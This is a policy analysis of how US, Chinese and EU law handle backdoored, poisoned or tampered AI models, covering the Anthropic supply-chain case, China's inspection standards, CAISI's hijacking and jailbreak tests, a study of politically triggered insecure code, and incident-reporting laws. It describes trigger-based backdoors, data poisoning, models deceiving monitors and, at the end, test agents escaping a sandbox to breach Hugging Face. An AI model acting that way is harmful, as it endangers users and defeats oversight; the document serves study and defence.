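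A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that section 3252 requires an adversary, and that a company enforcing its contract terms is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which reposts a news report under ABC's headline.

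The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in the FASCSA case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" its design. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes it as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that honest and open enforcement of restrictions isn't the kind of risk that the law lets the government punish with a blacklisting.

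Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the list, in which "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. The practical argument for the majority's reading is that a model that refuses an order in combat could do as much damage as one an enemy has disabled. But the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits and could have planned around them or bought from someone else, which it can't do with a backdoor it doesn't know about.

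Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding despite the California judgment. The order covers Pentagon work and doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The latest reported step came on 18 November, when the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

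### Did the government allege a hidden flaw?

The government's case concerned restrictions that Anthropic had announced and changes that the company might make in future. The government doesn't appear to have alleged that Claude contained a backdoor, a secret loyalty or any other hidden flaw. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned a claim closer to hidden tampering, which was that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government users, after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

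The ruling could still affect how the government deals with real hidden vulnerabilities. If motive doesn't matter, the Pentagon could act against a company whose executives had given a model a secret loyalty, and wouldn't have to prove what they intended. Intent is one of the hardest things to prove in such a case, because outsiders can rarely tell a deliberate flaw from an accident. The law would be harder to apply to an accidental flaw, since nobody manipulated anything to create it.

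Because the label is so broad, another agency that sees a company on the list can't tell whether the Pentagon suspects tampering or dislikes the company's terms. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials warn that companies may avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Their brief supports a rehearing, so it is advocacy, but the ruling does give companies that incentive. A Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief on the Pentagon's side.

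### Contract terms that forbid interference

While the case was in court, Trump turned the Pentagon's demand into a general policy. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June 2026, binds defence and intelligence agencies. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Agencies must also test systems for security and reliability.

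Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can use it to degrade a system, so the clause would cover many backdoors. A supplier can sign the clause but can't prove with current methods that it is true. If a backdoor came to light, the clause would give the government a strong contractual claim, but it wouldn't prevent the first attack.

The ban on modifications could also slow repairs. A supplier that discovers a backdoor in a model it hosts would normally replace the model at once. If its contract forbids this, it will have to warn the agency and wait. Agencies could avoid the delay by agreeing in advance on a procedure for urgent repairs.

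### What civilian agencies ask for

The main current terms for civilian purchases of language models come from memorandum M-26-04, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 11 December 2025. It requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that agencies must put these requirements in new contracts and, where practicable, in existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, an agency can terminate the contract.

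The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own contract templates based on the memorandum. The templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

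These terms are suited to catching systematic political bias, the mildest form of tampering on Banerjee and Aarne's scale, because users can notice and report it. A secret loyalty to a political party would also violate the neutrality rule, but the complaints process starts when a user sees an answer that looks wrong, so it would miss a dormant backdoor.

The disclosure terms may help more. A company that sells someone else's model may have to reveal any fine-tuning, filters or hidden instructions it added, and Pentagon buyers may ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model. An agency could use the answers to work out who had a chance to alter the model. But a contractor's knowledge will depend on its relationship with the developer, and the Pentagon's templates allow for this. A reseller that downloaded an open-weight model from a hosting site could comply while knowing nothing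 about the training data.

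## What does China require?

China comes closer than the EU or the US to requiring companies to look for backdoors. Under a national standard in effect since November 2025, providers of generative AI are to inspect their models for backdoors regularly. But the standard is only recommended, and assessors check those inspections by reading the company's own documents. The binding rule that deals most directly with data poisoning covers only chatbots designed for emotional companionship.

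| Instrument | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules on vulnerabilities in network products | Binding, in force since 1 September 2021 |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding, in force since 15 August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654, on the security of generative AI services | Recommended standard, in effect since 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45652, on the security of training data | Recommended standard, in effect since 1 November 2025 |
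| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance, published in September 2025 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | Binding, in force since 15 July 2026 |

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

China's basic rules for generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to companies that offer the technology to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use it without doing so. The rules probably wouldn't cover an AI assistant that a Chinese city bought for its own staff.

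Providers must use data and base models with "lawful sources" and take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data. But a base model downloaded under a valid licence can still contain a backdoor. The rules also require providers to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors and give them any technical help they need. Inspectors could perhaps use that power to ask for a model's weights, although the text doesn't mention weights.

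The measures are less clear about open-weight models. They cover services, including access through a programming interface, but a model file on a hosting site may not count as a service. Foreign buyers who download a Chinese model therefore can't assume that their version went through a Chinese security assessment.

### What the security assessment measures

Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. It doesn't set a deadline, but in practice companies do both before they launch a service to the public.

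The standard GB/T 45654 gives companies and regulators a detailed method for this work. The English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), includes these tests:

| Subject of the test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
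| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
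| Backdoors | None | The company has a detection method and records of using it |

For training data, "illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 types of risk, including incitement to subversion, age discrimination and breaches of privacy. Poisoned documents need not contain any of these. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have roughly a 1 in 150 chance of containing any of the 250. A 10 per cent sample would contain about 25 of them, but software that screens for prohibited content isn't designed to flag a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

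China requires models to be assessed before release, which is stricter timing than in Europe or the United States. The EU doesn't require prior approval for general-purpose models, and US federal rules mainly concern models that the government buys. But the Chinese assessment focuses on prohibited content, so a model with a dormant backdoor could pass every test of its answers.

The focus on content also makes China's rules harder to compare with Western ideas of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne's example of systematic bias is a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party. The 2023 measures require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", so a Chinese provider may have to introduce some of that bias to comply. Because the requirement is public, the bias isn't necessarily a secret modification, though a foreign user may object to it just as much.

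### The duty to inspect for backdoors

GB/T 45654 states that providers "shall" regularly inspect a model for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find. It suggests fine-tuning the model or using machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular material from what a model has learned. Further training often fails to remove a backdoor, but the standard doesn't specifically require providers to check whether the repair worked.

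The requirement also doesn't specify how often to inspect, which methods to use or what share of backdoors a method must detect. The assessor reads the company's technical plans and training records to check whether it has a way to detect and handle backdoors and has used it, so a company that ran a poor scanner once a year and kept good records could pass.

Even so, a company with no detection method or no records would fail this part of the assessment, whereas the European standard EN 304 223 doesn't mention backdoors. The clause also lets a provider switch to a better scanner without waiting for the Chinese standard to change.

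The standard is weaker on base models. A provider "should" tell the public which one it uses, but this is optional in the assessment. An earlier version, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required a supply chain security assessment of a model's underlying hardware and software. The 2025 standard doesn't appear to include that clause, though it does require regular security audits of development frameworks and code. Those audits could find malicious software but not a backdoor in the weights.

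### Data sources and poisoned data

The companion standard on training data, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), is more useful for tracing the source of a known problem. Developers must record the web address of each site they collect from, attach source information to individual samples and label each batch of training data. These records could show which batches contained pages from a poisoned site. ETSI's standard only recommends recording web addresses.

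Developers must also keep records of AI-generated data, including the provider and version of the system that generated it. These records could help them trace a flaw that one model passed to another through its outputs.

A more puzzling rule requires each source to supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, so a developer can use at most 100 sources for text in one language. If each website counted as a source, the rule would exclude almost the entire web, including an attacker's small site. Developers presumably count a whole web crawl as one source, in which case the rule doesn't exclude poisoned pages within the crawl.

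The standard describes targeted poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples with particular features so that the model gives wrong outputs for particular data. However, it says only that developers "should" (宜) look for poisoned data and repair or remove it. This is also optional in the assessment, so a developer can meet the standard without checking for poisoned data.

Both standards are recommended. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a commercial listing of GB/T 45654, classifies that standard as such. GB/T 45654 may have more practical influence than the label suggests, because it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. A company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, whose AI the Pentagon has banned, was among the companies that helped draft it.

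### A binding rule for companion chatbots

China's clearest binding duty on data poisoning comes from its measures on human-like AI services. Five government departments issued them, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and hold continuing emotional interactions with the public, but not work assistants, customer service and research tools that don't involve such interactions.

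Article 11, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires providers to clean and label training data and to prevent data poisoning and tampering. The duty covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. It is mandatory, unlike the clause in GB/T 45652, but the article doesn't define adequate prevention.

A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service or adds related functions, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers the handling of training data, among other subjects, and the provider submits a report of it to the provincial internet regulator. Regulators must review these reports every year and can inspect a provider that hasn't carried out its assessment properly. App stores must check a service's assessment and filing and refuse to list any service that breaks the rules.

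The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or for committing a serious one. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would probably cost a large company far more than the fine.

The most explicit poisoning rule covers AI companions but not coding assistants, which is odd. A poisoned companion could manipulate a lonely user, but a backdoored coding assistant could affect everyone who uses the software it writes.

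### Reporting a flaw to the state within two days

The 2021 rules on network products require suppliers to report security vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. According to the law firm Garrigues, a supplier must first act to verify the flaw, and must also fix it and advise users on precautions. If the flaw is in an upstream supplier's product or component, that upstream supplier must be notified immediately.

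Sources disagree about who has to report vulnerabilities. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a duty on network operators. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, extends the duty to researchers. But Garrigues and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* apply the two-day deadline to suppliers, and The Record cites Article 7(2).

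It is unclear whether the rules cover flaws in a model's weights. They apply to hardware and software, so security holes in the program that runs a model are covered. A regulator could argue that weights are part of a software product when a company sells them inside an application. GB/T 45654 gives this argument some support, because it mentions "model security vulnerabilities" and calls for providers to send security patches to models on users' devices. But the standard is only recommended and came after the 2021 rules, so it can't settle what they mean. No Chinese authority appears to have published a decision on the question.

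The official purpose is defensive. Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) summarises it as making sure suppliers fix flaws promptly and help users protect themselves. Early reports could also let the ministry warn hospitals or power companies before an attacker finds the same flaw.

Critics point out that the state may learn of a flaw before the supplier can fix it and could then exploit it. USCC states that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, uses reported vulnerabilities for espionage. Cary and Del Rosso argue in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that China turns reported flaws into weapons. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* presents their report as clear evidence that state-sponsored hackers receive the information. The Strategist's *How China is using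 network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) is more cautious, concluding from a Microsoft report that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised".

Both readings can be true, since the same report can help one agency defend networks and another attack them. This evidence concerns ordinary software. If the rules did cover model weights, both the benefit and the danger could be greater. Defenders who knew a trigger could block inputs containing it without waiting for the model to be repaired. But copies of an open-weight model can stay in use for years, so a spy who learned the trigger could exploit it for much longer than a typical software flaw.

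### What the newer texts add

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is guidance from Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies. It treats data poisoning as a security risk and warns that flaws in open-source base models can spread to products built on them, but it does not require anyone to test a base model.

The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding. Its new article on AI calls for more research, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no specific tests for models. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan. The higher fine could affect AI companies because the 2023 measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, but to impose it, a regulator would still have to connect a backdoor to a breach of a particular duty.

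In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicly warned about poisoned training data, but the warning created no new duty for developers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) accuses the same ministry of exploiting reported software flaws.

### What is known about enforcement

No Chinese regulator appears to have published a penalty for a backdoor in a model or for a failure to prevent data poisoning. The measures on companion chatbots are less than five months old, so the lack of cases under them means little. The 2023 measures have been in force for more than three years, but they don't specifically prohibit either.

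The best-known case connected with the 2021 vulnerability rules involved ordinary software. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and hadn't promptly told the ministry. The suspension shows that the ministry expects early reports, though it was much milder than closing a service.

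CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models. The backdoor inspection is especially vulnerable to that pressure because a company can save time by using a weak method and still produce the records an assessor expects.

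## What happens when a government tests a model itself?

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for testing foreign AI for backdoors. It gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI has since published at least five reports on Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. None of the four later reports describes a search for hidden triggers, and neither does NIST's summary of the first. The reports mainly measure the models' capabilities, and some also cover how easily outsiders can manipulate the models and how closely the models follow the Chinese government's views.

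### What the Action Plan asked for

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), as annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, contains two instructions on foreign models. The first is for CAISI and national security agencies to assess the risks of using adversaries' AI in the American economy, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The second is for CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

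Only the second instruction mentions publication. CAISI or an intelligence agency could have searched for backdoors and kept the results secret, so the public reports don't prove that nobody looked. But a city council choosing a model can use only published results. The plan is also a policy recommendation, not a law, and its instruction on backdoors sets no deadline or testing method.

Michael Depp, then a researcher at CNAS, wanted the government to go further and support groups that release versions of Chinese models fine-tuned to remove the talking points and censorship. That could make a model more neutral, but a backdoor might survive the fine-tuning, and buyers might trust the modified version more than they should.

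### What CAISI tested

| Models | Report | Capability | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Political bias | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned in NIST's summary |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
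| Kimi K3, with the UK | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | No | No |

"Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection against an AI agent.

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

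DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives at rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese on one set of questions.

The security results are a good reason not to let these models read untrusted email, but they aren't evidence of sabotage, because weak safety training would produce the same numbers.

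In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested it on eight capability benchmarks and compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models. Kimi scored 40 per cent on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

The political results are more relevant to hidden behaviour. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. An evaluator who used only English would have missed most of the bias. CAISI found the bias because it knew which subjects and languages to try, but someone looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what to try.

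CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its report contains no security tests, even though earlier DeepSeek models had done so badly on them. CAISI used nine benchmarks and compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. Overall, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. The model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

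CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the security tests. Its main capability comparison was with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also withstood an automated search for new attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed US models. Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

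CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, so it had the access that a scanner such as Microsoft's requires. The scanner might not have worked, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and frontier models can be far larger (DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion).

### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

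The security company CrowdStrike came closer to a search for hidden triggers. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied one line of background about the customer. The line might mention a bank, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, none of which should affect the code. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the line, a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They also tested other models, including two from Western companies, with the same prompts. They used R1's published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results.

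Another language model graded the security of each program on a five-point scale. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automated grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

R1 produced code with severe flaws 19 per cent of the time when given no political or other background, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the relative increase is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points.

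Each version of the background line produced only 250 answers, so the Tibetan result is a difference between 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. With 121 versions, a few would look unusual by chance. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. That pattern is harder to attribute to chance, but the company didn't publish the result for each version or explain how it had corrected for testing so many. It also didn't say whether the automated grader's input included the political words, which might have influenced its scores.

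If the effect is real, there are several possible causes besides a planted backdoor:

- **A side effect of political training.** CrowdStrike thinks this is plausible. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the party's views, and the model may have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general, including bad code. Researchers call such unintended spillover emergent misalignment.
- **A reaction to any controversial group.** OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary of earlier coverage of the research, includes the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. Many developers train models to be wary of such groups, so the cause may not be specific to Chinese politics.
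- **Conflict between helping and refusing.** R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after its reasoning had produced a detailed plan for the program. A model that is close to refusing might also do a worse job when it does answer, though CrowdStrike didn't test this.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. One of its examples supports that view, because the program R1 wrote for a Tibetan bank had security holes but also wasn't valid code in the requested language. A saboteur would want the program to work so that the customer would install it. But a careful attacker could make a backdoor act only some of the time, so the weak effect doesn't rule one out.

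Someone could narrow down the causes by repeating the experiment with more names, including groups that are controversial outside China but not inside it. CAISI had R1's weights and has published three reports since CrowdStrike's study, but none describes such a test. Even an accidental effect would matter to a Tibetan organisation that installed the code, but a law that applies only to deliberate tampering wouldn't cover it.

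### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

CAISI tested most of these models after their developers had published them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a way for US agencies to test models earlier. The order is in force, but developers can choose whether to take part.

The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process:

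1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
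5. The developer and the government choose partners for early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which could be some time before the public gets it. Breaking Defense (2026) instead describes the 30 days as the period before publication.

Breaking Defense also argues that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. The NSA could run the benchmark on a model that is already available. But the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer whose executives had planted a secret loyalty could therefore decline to submit its model for testing before release.

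The order's benchmark measures whether a model could help someone attack computers. The integrity of the model itself is outside the order's stated scope, and the order doesn't mention backdoors, data poisoning or tampering with weights. It mentions insider risk only as something the government must guard against when it handles a developer's model.

Agencies could still use their access to look for backdoors if the developer agreed. The order doesn't specify whether "access" includes the weights. If it means only sending prompts, agencies would face the usual limits of black-box tests, with at most 30 days to find a trigger.

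The White House had introduced the framework by 12 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require a public report, so a buyer may never learn that the government tested a model or what it found.

In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, so any such instruction didn't stop all publication.

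### What the UK AI Security Institute adds

The UK AI Security Institute knows a good deal about poisoning, since some of its researchers worked on the experiment with 250 poisoned documents. It provides Inspect, the software that CAISI uses to run many of its tests. But its joint assessment with CAISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

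The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and it finished the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

A company can use these results to judge how dangerous Kimi K3 would be in an attacker's hands, but not whether it is safe to use on the company's own network. The institutes published them on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and said the way the model was hosted had limited their choice of tests. They updated the assessment on 12 August without adding a test for hidden triggers.

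### What a clean report is worth to a buyer

Suppose the city council's software firm wants to build its assistant on GLM-5.2. CAISI's report gives evidence that the model resists known hijacking attacks, which matters if the assistant will read residents' emails. But CAISI tested the version it downloaded and ran, so its evidence doesn't cover the firm's fine-tuned version. CAISI also warns that testing the model through a provider's servers could give different results.

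The same report gives the council almost no evidence about whether the model has a dormant backdoor. If a trigger appeared in one in every million ordinary prompts, a test with 30,000 different prompts would have about a 3 per cent chance of including the trigger.

CAISI called its first DeepSeek results preliminary and said that including a model in its report didn't mean recommending it, according to MeriTalk. A purchasing officer could still easily take "evaluated by CAISI" to mean that a model had been cleared as secure. NIST says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

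Buyers would learn more about backdoors from a government report if it listed the kinds of trigger that testers searched for and whether they used the model's weights. The report would also need to include how often the same method finds backdoors that researchers have planted in similar models. Without that figure, "no backdoor found" could mean either that the model is probably clean or that the method rarely finds backdoors.

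## Who must be told when a backdoor is found?

A developer that finds a backdoor in its own model may not have to tell any authority if the backdoor hasn't yet caused serious harm. US state laws on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act mostly require a report only after harm to people or property. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require one earlier, but it isn't clear that it covers a model's weights. Bills in the US Congress would require earlier reports, mostly from companies that supply the Pentagon.

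In a hypothetical case, a large American developer discovers in November 2026 that poisoned web pages have planted a backdoor in its coding model. When a prompt contains a certain phrase, the model writes code with security holes. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer sells it in the United States and the EU. As far as the developer knows, nobody has used the backdoor or been harmed by it. One customer is a local firm that builds software for its city council.

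| Instrument | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Adopted, applies from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not, even after that date |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
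| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning | Possibly, if the model is part of a software product |
| Senate bill S. 4656 | Proposed | A Pentagon under secretary | 72 hours | Yes, if it supplies the Pentagon |
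| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Unclear |
| Section 1501 of the House defence bill | Proposed | A Pentagon official | "Prompt" | Unclear, even if the Pentagon uses the model |

### Three of the four state categories require harm

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as any of four events:

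- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

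A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

The hypothetical backdoor has injured nobody, which rules out the first three categories. Even if someone had been hurt, the first might not apply. The developer's own training run changed the weights, so a lawyer could argue that the modification was authorised, even though the developer didn't know about the poisoned pages. Swapping of the weights file by an intruder would fit the wording better.

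The fourth category requires the model itself to deceive. A backdoor stays hidden during the developer's tests, but the person who wrote the poisoned pages is the deceiver, and the model only responds to a phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would come closer to qualifying, since it might deliberately behave well whenever it recognised a test. The state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

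SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learned that its model had written faulty code for a hospital's ventilators, the danger alone would not make this a critical safety incident.

A report to California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to identify the backdoor's trigger or the affected versions. The public can't obtain the report under California's records law, although the state may share it with the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

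SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn its customers. If the developer releases a substantially modified version to remove the backdoor, it must publish a new transparency report, but that report has to cover items such as supported languages and intended uses. The local firm could install the repaired model without learning that the code it had already delivered to the council might contain security flaws.

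### New York and Illinois use the same definition

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline is a marked departure from California's 15 days. The shorter deadline matters only for events that must be reported.

The new state office must collect the same four pieces of information as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says that only New York's attorney general can enforce the act and that private parties can't sue under it. The local firm therefore couldn't use the act to claim compensation from a developer that had kept quiet about a backdoor.

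Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI. So the hypothetical backdoor would probably fall outside that law too.

### The Hugging Face breach

Lawyers can compare the definition with a real event. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a test environment without internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

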